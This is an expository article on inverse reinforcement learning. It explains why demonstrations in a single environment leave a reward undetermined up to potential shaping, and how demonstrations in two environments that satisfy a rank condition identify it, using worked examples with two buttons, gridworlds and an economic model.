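# Why learning a reward from demonstrations requires varied environments, and what that costs for physical robots

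## Why demonstrations in one environment do not determine the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. A reward is a number attached to each thing the agent can do in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. His reasons, according to LessWrong's introduction to the subject, included that humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can inspect, and that a machine learning a task from demonstrations may benefit from also learning the demonstrator's reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal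 control decisions reveal the coefficients of the cost behind them, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to recover utility functions from observed choices.

Different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so a learner that sees only the behaviour cannot tell which of them the demonstrator has. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), this ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the reward's intended use. Most of the ambiguity is therefore harmless if the learner will act in the same environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can cause harm if the environment changes.

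### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor make up the environment, and a reward f(s,a) completes the decision problem.

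Suppose an agent is always in one of two places, A or B, and has two buttons. Button 1 leaves it where it is, and button 2 moves it to the other place. Pressing either button gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. The discount factor is 0.5.

A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there. An agent that stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the value of B is 2. An agent that moves from A to B and stays there gets nothing for the first press and then 2, discounted by half, so the value of A is 1. No policy does better, so the optimal policy is to press button 2 in A and button 1 in B.

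Many people simply copy that policy. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy to the demonstrations with supervised learning, and it needs no access to the environment, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But a copied policy suits the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted and can fail in others, which is the starting point of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the two buttons are swapped, so that 1 now moves and 2 now stays. The copied policy still presses 2 in A, so it stays there for ever. In B, it presses 1 and leaves. A learner who knew that the demonstrator wanted to be in B could work out the new policy from the new wiring and the old reward.

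Cao and colleagues connect this to an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules goes wrong when a government changes those circumstances. Predicting what people will do next requires knowing what stays the same when circumstances change. IRL assumes that this is the reward. The case for inferring the reward rests largely on its being transferable, meaning that its optimal policy still performs well under the demonstrator's true reward in an environment that the learner has not seen demonstrated.

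### The rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the reward R depends only on the state, and a policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

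Here P_a is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a in every state, P_π is the same table for an agent that follows π, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of state values under π. Multiplying that list by P_π gives the expected value of the next state when the agent follows π, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value when the agent takes a instead. The condition therefore requires that no deviation lead to a next state with a higher expected value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh at Seoul National University, derives this in a few lines. The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) drops out of the comparison between actions and only the value of the next state remains.

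In the two-place example, x is the reward in A and y is the reward in B. Under the observed policy, B has value 2y and A has value x + y. The condition becomes 2y ≥ x + y, or y ≥ x, so any reward that is at least as high in B as in A satisfies it.

The zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment, because all policies are equally good under it. Setting R = 0 makes the left side of the inequality zero for every policy, and zero satisfies the inequality. Ng and Russell called the existence of such a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy". They proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This gives the learner an answer, but nothing in the demonstrations supports that answer over the others in the set.

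If the reward may depend on the action too, an even simpler reward can explain any demonstrations. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the observed action and zero for every other. If the positive reward is the same in every state, an agent that always takes the observed action collects the maximum at every step, under any dynamics. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but an agent maximising it would still press 2 in A and 1 in B after the electrician's visit, just as it would under behavioural cloning.

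Not all of this ambiguity matters. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment that one could build on those states. Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change any decision, and neither does multiplying all rewards by a positive number, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same agent. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, because it can be removed by fixing the lowest reward at 0 and the highest at 1. They also count the zero reward as a case of it. No amount of evidence can rule out the zero reward, so they only require a learner to succeed with agents that have preferences.

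Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and it is the kind that matters for transfer. Two rewards may differ in substance, and would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but lead to the same behaviour in the one the learner observes. In their example, an agent on a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square x and stops there. Perhaps x is the only square with a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, but it would differ if the walls were moved. Amin and Singh give a layout in which x is at least 11 steps away, y is at most 4, and the agent heads for y. Further observation can remove this kind of ambiguity if the learner sees something new.

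Amin and Singh also measured how large the ambiguity can be. They simulated a 10 × 10 grid where one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had none. The learner saw the agent's complete policy in a single maze and chose a reward consistent with it, using a rule like Ng and Russell's. They tried 100 random mazes with several settings of the rule, and even with the best combination of maze and setting, the learner misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, over half the range. None of this error came from sampling noise, because the learner knew the policy exactly. The figure applies only to that rule and that kind of maze.

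### Demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions

An optimal demonstrator is implausible, and because it always takes the best action, its behaviour doesn't show how much better that action is than the others. Most work on identifiability therefore assumes an entropy-regularised demonstrator, which chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability. This demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of f(s,a) + λH, where H is the entropy of its choice in each state, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions, and λ > 0 is the weight on entropy. As λ approaches zero, its behaviour approaches that of an optimal demonstrator.

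The resulting policy has a simple form. Let V(s) be the best achievable value of state s, with the entropy term counted in, and let

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′)

be the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards. The sum runs over next states s′. Then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where the last sum runs over actions. With λ = 1, the demonstrator in the two-place example presses the button that leads to B, or keeps it there, about 62 per cent of the time, and the other button 38 per cent.

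Those percentages give the learner information that a perfect demonstrator's choices would not. The natural logarithm of 62/38 is about 0.5, which is the difference in Q between the two buttons. If the learner knows λ, it can also determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward would make the demonstrator choose the better button more often. The learner can usually rule out a constant reward too, because under entropy regularisation it would make the agent press all buttons equally often. Kim and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the stock example of a constant reward has given people the wrong idea that rewards are never identifiable.

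So the noise helps, and it is natural to hope that it helps enough. It does not. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains, and the derivation is short. Take the logarithm of the policy, multiply by λ and write out Q:

λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s).

Solve for the reward:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) + v(s),

with v = V. Every reward that produces π must have this form, with its own value function in the place of v. The learner knows π, T, γ and λ, but has never seen v.

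Cao and colleagues showed that the demonstrations do not rule out any choice of v. Let v be any function that assigns one number to each state, and define f by the formula. If v is the value function for this f, then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the expression for V(s) gives λ log Σ π(a|s)exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equations for the value function. To show that no other function does, let g be the gap between the true value function and v, divided by λ. The equations imply that the largest value of g is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Because γ is less than 1, the largest value cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative, so g is zero everywhere. Hence v is the value function for f, and π is the corresponding policy.

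Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and k actions, the reward consists of |S| × k numbers. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to 1. That leaves |S| numbers free, the values v(s). A grid of 100 squares with five actions has 500 unknown rewards, and knowing the policy perfectly determines 400 independent combinations of them. Raising v by the same amount c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which changes no decision. Other changes to v can change which decisions are best in a different environment.

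If v = 0 everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s). It contains no dynamics term, so the same policy is optimal for it in every environment. This is the earlier reward for taking the observed action, adapted to noisy demonstrators. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that searching over rewards of this form with a standard IRL method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. A learner can therefore carry out IRL, fit the demonstrations perfectly, and end up with the same policy that cloning would have given.

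### Reward now against reward later

Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations differ by a term v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)], where v can be chosen freely and the expectation is over the next state. Researchers call adding such a term potential shaping. The agent gains v(s) for being in s and loses γ·E[v(s′)] for where its action is likely to take it. One step later it gains v(s′), which is worth γ·v(s′) after discounting and on average cancels the earlier loss. Over a whole lifetime, only v at the starting state remains, and the agent cannot affect where it started. Shaping therefore moves reward between the present and the future without changing the ranking of policies, so an observer cannot tell from the demonstrations whether an action has a high reward itself or leads to a valuable state.

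The idea comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who wanted to know how an engineer could add hints to a reward without spoiling the task. (Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and much later work use the opposite sign, with a potential Φ = −v.) They also showed that shaping and rescaling are the only changes to a reward that are safe without further assumptions about the decision problem. In their version, the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it cancels under any dynamics. A reward f(s,a) cannot depend on that state. It can only include an average over possible next states, which depends on the dynamics of the particular environment.

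Skalse and colleagues confirmed that, for rewards of the form f(s,a), an entropy-regularised policy leaves only potential shaping undetermined, while an optimal policy leaves a larger family of possible rewards. The learner can infer only which actions are best from an optimal policy, so it could lower the reward of any other action by any amount and still match the demonstrations.

### The two buttons, before and after the swap

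Shape the true reward of the two-place example with v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −4. Since γ = 0.5, the arithmetic is easy.

| Press | True reward | v(here) − 0.5 × v(next) | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 in A (stays in A) | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Button 2 in A (moves to B) | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Button 1 in B (stays in B) | 1 | −4 + 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Button 2 in B (moves to A) | 1 | −4 − 0 = −4 | −3 |

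The rival reward gives 2 for moving to B, −1 for each press spent staying there, and −3 for leaving, but its best policy is the same as the true reward's. From B, staying for ever is worth −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − …, or −2, which is better than going to A and coming back to stay, worth −3 + 0.5 × 1 = −2.5. From A, moving to B is worth 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, which is better than waiting one press before moving, worth 0.5. The values 1 and −2 are, as expected, the true values 1 and 2 with v added. The differences in value between the buttons are also unchanged, so at λ = 1 an entropy-regularised agent with the rival reward presses towards B 62 per cent of the time, like the real demonstrator. No set of demonstrations in this environment could distinguish the two rewards.

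We now swap the buttons and keep both rewards as they are in the table. Each entry below is the reward for the press plus half the best value of the place it now leads to.

| Press after the swap | Value under the true reward | Value under the rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1 in A (now moves to B) | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Button 2 in A (now stays in A) | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
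| Button 1 in B (now moves to A) | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Button 2 in B (now stays in B) | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | −3 + 0.5 × 1 = −2.5 |

The best policy under the true reward still goes to B and stays there, but under the rival reward the best policy goes to A and stays there. An agent that acts on the rival reward therefore earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1 if it starts in A, and 1 instead of 2 if it starts in B. The regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned one, is 1 from either place.

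The copied policy presses these same wrong buttons, so in this instance learning a reward first is no better than copying, and with a noisy agent it is worse. At λ = 1, the copied policy presses towards A 62 per cent of the time after the swap, because it repeats the demonstrator's old frequencies. An agent that plans with the rival reward does so 97 per cent of the time.

When the learner wrote down the rival reward, it subtracted γ times v at the state each press led to, to cancel the v added on arrival there. After the swap, each press leads to a different state, so the two terms no longer cancel. They leave a discrepancy of γ times the difference between v at the new destination and v at the old one. This adds 2 to the reward for every press that now ends in A and subtracts 2 for every press that now ends in B, which outweighs the true reward of 1 for being in B. If v(B) had been close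 enough to v(A), the discrepancy would have been small and the rival reward would still have produced the right policy after the swap. The learner has no way of knowing whether the two values are close enough.

The rival reward may seem implausible because it depends on which button the agent presses. A learner that allowed only rewards that depend on the place would have excluded it, and some researchers defend restrictions of that sort. Allowing more general rewards makes the problem worse. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state. In the original environment, button 1 in A never leads to B, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for that transition. After the swap, the value of pressing button 1 in A depends on that reward. They proved more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any expected values for the new environment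 and find a reward that produces them while fitting the old data perfectly. They point out that this applies to training in simulation and then deploying in the real world, where the dynamics differ slightly.

Collecting more demonstrations in the same environment does not solve this problem. Villin and colleagues express this through the curvature of the learner's objective, which measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward. The curvature is zero along the shaping directions, so the learner cannot estimate the reward along them however many trajectories it collects. It also cannot estimate rewards in states that the agent cannot reach. A few demonstrations with the buttons swapped would distinguish the true reward from the rival better than any number without the swap, because the noisy demonstrator would press button 1 in A about 62 per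 cent of the time under the true reward and about 3 per cent under the rival. A rank condition on the dynamics determines whether demonstrations in a second environment are enough to identify the reward.

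## How demonstrations in two different environments can determine the reward

If the demonstrator pursues the same reward in two environments, the learner gets two sets of candidate rewards, and the true reward is in both. Cao and colleagues proved that when the environments differ in the right way, the two sets share only the true reward and copies of it with a constant added. Adding a constant never affects behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this result into a test that uses only the dynamics and discount factors, so a researcher can run it before collecting any demonstrations.

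### Setting two expressions for the reward equal

For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, the policy in one environment gives the reward in terms of an unknown value function. With subscripts for the two environments,

f(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a)v₁(s′)

f(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a)v₂(s′).

The left sides are the same reward, so the right sides must agree for every state and action. Moving the unknowns to one side gives

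[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a)v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a)v₂(s′)] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The learner knows everything on the right side from watching the demonstrator. The left side is linear in the unknown values, so this is a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns for each state. A grid of 100 squares with five actions gives 500 equations in 200 unknowns. Once the learner has solved for v₁, the first expression gives the reward.

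Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, because some equations may follow from others. Adding c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) everywhere and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂), and the equations still hold. A learner can therefore at best determine the reward up to an additive constant.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing when this is so. Their definition considers two functions w₁ and w₂ on the states that satisfy

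w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a)w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a)w₂(s′) for all s and a,

and requires that at least one of them be constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term, so the definition rules out any shaping, other than a constant, that would go unnoticed in both environments. It is hard to check as it stands, since it speaks of all possible functions, and Rolland and colleagues point out that the 2021 paper did not check it in its own experiments.

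### The rank condition

Rolland and colleagues collect the coefficients of the linear system in a matrix. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for an agent that takes a in every state. Each action contributes the rows

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ],

and the full matrix stacks these blocks for all the actions. (The second block should carry a minus sign, but this makes no difference to the rank.) The rank is the number of independent equations. The demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

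rank = 2|S| − 1.

A rank of 2|S| − 1 is sufficient because the matrix has 2|S| columns, so the solution can vary in only one direction, which is the constant shift. The learner therefore knows v₁ up to a constant, and substituting v₁ into the expression for f gives the reward up to a constant.

The condition is also necessary. If the rank is lower, some other pair (w₁, w₂) solves the system with zeros on the right-hand side. Adding w₁ to v₁ and w₂ to v₂ changes both expressions for the reward by the same amount, so the altered reward fits both policies as well as the true one does. The two rewards differ by more than a constant. If w₁ − γ₁T₁ₐw₁ had the same value c in every state, w₁ would equal c/(1 − γ₁) everywhere, because I − γ₁T₁ₐ is invertible. The same argument shows that if either w₁ or w₂ is constant, the other must be too, so the rank condition and the value-distinguishing condition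 are equivalent.

With three environments, the learner sets the expression for the first equal to the expression for each of the others. This gives 3|S| unknowns, and the required rank is 3|S| − 1, or n|S| − 1 for n environments. Three environments can determine the reward even when no two of them can, because each pair may share a non-constant shaping term that the third does not.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition geometrically. The shaping terms of one environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Demonstrations in two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the only rewards in both subspaces are constant.

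The same paper restates an earlier theorem by its authors that makes the strongest case for varying the environment. It concerns a set of environments that includes some environment and every sufficiently small change to its transition probabilities. A learned reward is guaranteed to transfer exactly to the whole set if and only if the reward has been identified up to a constant. Guaranteeing transfer under arbitrary small changes therefore requires knowing as much about the reward as guaranteeing it under every change. If nothing restricts the reward in advance, demonstrations in a single environment cannot identify it that precisely.

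### The two buttons again

In the example of the two places, pressing button 1 means staying and pressing button 2 means moving to the other place, until an electrician swaps the buttons. The candidate values of A and B are p and q before the swap, and r and u after it. With a discount factor of 0.5, each press has the following shaping term.

| Press | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
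| Button 1 in A | p − 0.5p | r − 0.5u |
| Button 2 in A | p − 0.5q | r − 0.5r |
| Button 1 in B | q − 0.5q | u − 0.5r |
| Button 2 in B | q − 0.5p | u − 0.5u |

A change to the reward is undetectable in both environments only if the two columns agree in every row. Adding the two rows for button 1 gives p + q = r + u. Subtracting the row for button 2 in A from the row for button 1 in A gives q − p = r − u. Together these imply q = r and p = u. The first row then becomes 0.5p = q − 0.5p, so p = q and all four numbers are equal. The only undetectable change therefore adds the same amount to the reward for every press. This leaves one free direction out of four, so the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1.

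The rival reward from the earlier example used p = 0 and q = −4, which makes the entries before the swap 0, 2, −2 and −4. Matching them after the swap would require r = 4 for button 2 in A and u = −8 for button 2 in B. But then the shaping term for button 1 in A would be 8 instead of the required 0, so the rival reward cannot fit the demonstrations after the swap.

The learner can also recover the true reward from the percentages. At λ = 1, the demonstrator presses towards B 62 per cent of the time in both environments. In A, the log ratio on the right of the linear system is 0.5 for button 1 and −0.5 for button 2, and in B the signs are reversed. Solving the system gives B a value 1 higher than A, both before and after the swap. Substituting this into either expression for the reward gives one number for A and another for B, regardless of the button, and the two differ by exactly 1. The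 learner has therefore found, without assuming it, that the demonstrator's reward depends on the place and not the button.

### Random dynamics and a noisy grid

Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics and rewards with 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 random seeds, the rank was 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1, so two demonstrators would always have been enough. This is unsurprising, because the rewards fill a space of 90 dimensions, the shaping terms of each environment occupy only 18 of them, and two such subspaces chosen at random will almost never share more than they must. But real environments are not random draws. A heavier pan, for example, barely changes a kitchen's dynamics, so the result is little guide to how often two realistic environments would meet the rank requirement.

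The gridworld is closer to a designed experiment. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares. With probability 1 − α it moves as intended, and with probability α it lands on a random neighbouring square. The two environments had α = 0.4 and α = 0.2, with the same discount factor of 0.9. The reward combined a value for each square with a penalty for each direction: 30 for right, 20 for down, 10 for left and nothing for up. The pair satisfied the rank condition, and solving the linear system recovered the reward up to a constant. The method also worked with the penalties removed, although the learner was not told that the reward then depended only on the square. Both experiments gave the learner the exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but do not test learning from a limited number of demonstrations.

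Why does a change in the noise suffice? Suppose v₁ and v₂ give the same shaping term at the two noise levels. For two actions in the same square, the noise contributes equally, so only the intended destinations x and y can make a difference. This means that 0.6 × (v₁(x) − v₁(y)) must equal 0.8 × (v₂(x) − v₂(y)). Chains of such comparisons connect all the squares (at the edge of the grid, an agent that tries to leave stays where it is), so v₂ must be 0.75 × v₁ plus a constant. Putting this back into the equations leaves

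v₁(s) = 0.9 × (average of v₁ over the neighbours of s) + constant.

This equation implies that the largest value of v₁ is at most ten times the constant and the smallest is at least ten times the constant, so v₁ is the same everywhere. The same argument works for any two different noise levels below 1, even 0.4 and 0.399, although the demonstrator behaves almost identically in those two environments.

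### Testing the condition on estimated dynamics

The slightest error in a matrix's entries can change its rank. A researcher who estimates the dynamics from observation may therefore get a full-rank matrix even when the true dynamics wouldn't give one. Rolland and colleagues replace the rank with a quantity that changes gradually.

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and a singular value of zero marks a direction that it flattens completely. Here the smallest singular value is always zero, because of the constant shift. The rank condition holds exactly when the second smallest is positive. (The theorem's statement says "eigenvalue", but the proof uses singular values, as it must for a matrix that is generally not square.)

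Suppose every estimated table of transition probabilities lies within ε of the true one, where ε bounds the largest amount by which the error can stretch a vector. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the matrix built from the estimates. With k actions, the true environments satisfy the rank condition if

σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

The proof uses Weyl's inequality, a standard result that an error in a matrix changes each singular value by at most the size of the error. The right side of the test is an upper bound on that size, so if σ exceeds that bound, the true second smallest singular value cannot be zero. A pair that fails the test may still identify the reward, but the researcher needs better estimates to find out.

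For the swapped buttons, σ is 1 and the test requires ε < 1. In an environment with two states, ε is at most twice the largest error in any single probability, so the estimates could be wrong by almost 50 percentage points and still pass. Suppose that, instead of swapping the buttons, the electrician leaves a loose wire, so that each button does the other's job once in a hundred presses. The exact rank is still 3, but σ falls to about 0.009, so the researcher would have to know every probability to within half a percentage point. With larger errors, the researcher couldn't tell that the two environments differ.

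Rolland and colleagues show that the required number of samples grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Their bound also grows with the number of states. For a grid of 100 squares and four actions, it requires about 4.5 million sampled moves per action to be 95 per cent sure of an error below 0.1. That figure assumes no knowledge of how the grid works. A researcher who knew everything about the grid except its noise level could use far fewer.

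Cao and colleagues had already noted that when the second smallest singular value is small compared with the largest, small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics turn into large errors in the reward. Passing the rank test therefore means that the reward is recoverable in principle, and the size of σ gives some idea of how hard it will be to recover.

### Differences that do not help

Observing the demonstrator for longer in one environment adds no independent equations. Cao and colleagues illustrated this in a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, giving the learner the exact policy and the exact dynamics. They fitted a reward from six random starting points, and each time the fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy for a second discount factor, all six fitted rewards came close to the true one. *A Lecture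 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the same limit in 2002 for models of how people choose over time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result in 2026 to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

A second environment can also be very different from the first and still add nothing useful. Suppose the buttons in the two-place example do nothing, and chance alone decides where the agent goes next. In one environment it lands in A nine times out of ten, and in the other it lands in B nine times out of ten. Someone who loves A and someone who loves B will both press the two buttons equally often in both environments, because pressing makes no difference. The rank is 2, one less than the learner needs.

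Yet the learner can find out a lot by pairing the original environment with one where the buttons do nothing. In that second environment, any preference between the buttons must come from the reward for the press itself. The true reward does not depend on the button, so the demonstrator would press both equally often. Someone with the rival reward would choose button 2 in A 88 per cent of the time, because it earns 2 there and button 1 earns nothing. The learner can then use the original environment, where the buttons work, to find out which place the demonstrator prefers. The rank for this pair is 3. The usefulness of a second environment depends on whether the change in dynamics separates the reward for an action from the value of where it leads, and the distance between the two sets of dynamics is a poor guide to that.

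### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Demonstrations can leave the reward ambiguous no matter how many environments they cover. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, a part of the state, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its present value. If no action influences the weather in any of the environments, the demonstrations cannot identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant, even if the weather affects everything else in the environment and follows different laws in different environments.

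Suppose the demonstrator receives a bonus of 10 whenever it rains, wherever they are and whatever they do. The expected bonus is the same under every policy, so it doesn't affect any decision. Someone who hates rain and someone who loves it will therefore behave identically if their other preferences are the same, and a learner couldn't tell them apart even after watching them in a hundred climates.

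The algebra confirms this. Let g(w) be any bonus that depends only on the weather w. In environment i, define uᵢ(w) as the expected discounted total of all the bonuses from now on, starting from weather w. Then

g(w) = uᵢ(w) − γᵢ E[uᵢ(w′)],

because the total from now on is today's bonus plus the discounted total from tomorrow. So g is a shaping term in environment i, with uᵢ as its potential. This holds in every environment, whatever its weather and discount factor, and g therefore lies in the set of shaping terms that all the environments share. If the weather has m possible values, the learner cannot determine m numbers, one for each kind of weather, where the rank condition allows only one. With two environments the rank is then at most 2|S| − m.

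The learner can still find out whether the demonstrator prefers to be indoors when it rains, because the demonstrator controls whether to be indoors. The only part of the reward it cannot learn is the part that depends on the weather alone. A designer could recover such a part by adding an environment where the agent can influence the variable, which is easy for a lamp that flickers at random but impossible for the weather. The missing information does no harm if the agent cannot influence the variable in any environment where the learned reward will be used, which is one reason to accept less than full identification.

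Rolland and colleagues also examined an economic model in which both obstacles seem to be present. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that fluctuates regardless of what it does. The model had 400 states (20 levels of capital by 20 of productivity) and 20 investment choices. The two environments differed in the size of the productivity shocks, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The required rank was 799, but the actual rank was 552. The exogenous variable accounts for only 19 of the missing 247 ranks. The rest probably arises because an investment changes the firm's capital in the same way in both environments. Any potential with the same expected next value under both shock distributions produces the same shaping term in each environment, however it varies with capital. Restricting the reward to a combination of three known features removed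 all the ambiguity.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that one reward f(s,a) applies in both environments. A person's preferences may be stable without meeting this assumption. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-place example finds moving tiring. The effort comes with button 2 before the swap and with button 1 afterwards, so no single reward for each place and button describes both situations. With exact policies, the learner would detect this, because the four equations contain only three independent ones and in this case contradict each other. Cao and colleagues allow for this by stating that a reward consistent with both policies either does not exist or is unique up to a constant.

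The demonstrator must also have adapted fully to each environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the two demonstrators could be one person observed before and after the environment changes, but people have habits. If this person went on pressing the old buttons after the swap, the two policies would be identical and the right side of every equation would be zero. The only solution would be constant values, so the learner would recover λ log π(a|s) plus a constant as the reward, which describes the person's habit rather than their goal.

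The exact form of the randomness in the demonstrator's choices matters less. Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank condition applies if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy, because this changes only the right side of the equations, which is known. The learner must still know which function to use. The theorem does not cover demonstrators who always take the best action, or those who usually take it but occasionally choose at random, regardless of how good the alternatives are. If the demonstrator is entropy-regularised and λ is unknown but equal in both environments, the error matters little. λ multiplies the whole right side, so a wrong value rescales the recovered reward without changing which policy is optimal for it. If λ differs between the environments, perhaps because the demonstrator is more careful in one of them, a learner who assumes it is the same will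 attribute the difference to the reward.

Finally, the learner must know the dynamics and the complete policy in both environments, including the probabilities of actions the demonstrator almost never takes. Cao and colleagues note that the observed frequencies converge to the true ones if the record is endless and every state keeps recurring. In a finite record, rare actions cause the most trouble, because the equations contain logarithms of probabilities. Mistaking a probability of one in two thousand for one in a thousand shifts an equation by 0.69λ, as much as mistaking 25 per cent for 50. The learner can therefore infer a badly wrong reward from a pair of environments that satisfies the rank condition if it knows the policies only approximately.

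## The case for one environment with a restricted reward

Researchers often have no second environment to observe. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show how people would respond to a lower one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, describes how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

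Such predictions depend on assumptions about the reward. Demonstrations from an entropy-regularised demonstrator in one environment leave one number in the reward undetermined for each state, so the assumptions must provide about as many constraints as there are states. If they provide enough constraints and are true, the learner does not need a second environment.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

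Many researchers assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. If two actions in the same state earn the same reward, the demonstrator can prefer one of them only for where it leads. Writing out the reward for actions a and b and subtracting gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ Σ (T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b))v(s′).

Only v is unknown in these equations. Cao and colleagues proved that the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the equations determine v up to a constant. To check this, a researcher picks one action, subtracts every other action's table of transition probabilities from its table, and stacks the differences in a matrix. That matrix must have rank |S| − 1 for the condition to hold.

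In the two-place example, the difference between the two buttons' tables has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required. The demonstrator presses button 2 in A 62 per cent of the time, which is a log ratio of 0.5. With γ = 0.5, B must therefore be worth 1 more than A, and the reward formula then gives a reward 1 higher in B, which is correct. The restriction excludes the rival reward, which gives 0 for button 1 in A and 2 for button 2. It also excludes every other shaped version, because the shaping terms in A are p − 0.5p for button 1 and p − 0.5q for button 2, which are equal only if p = q.

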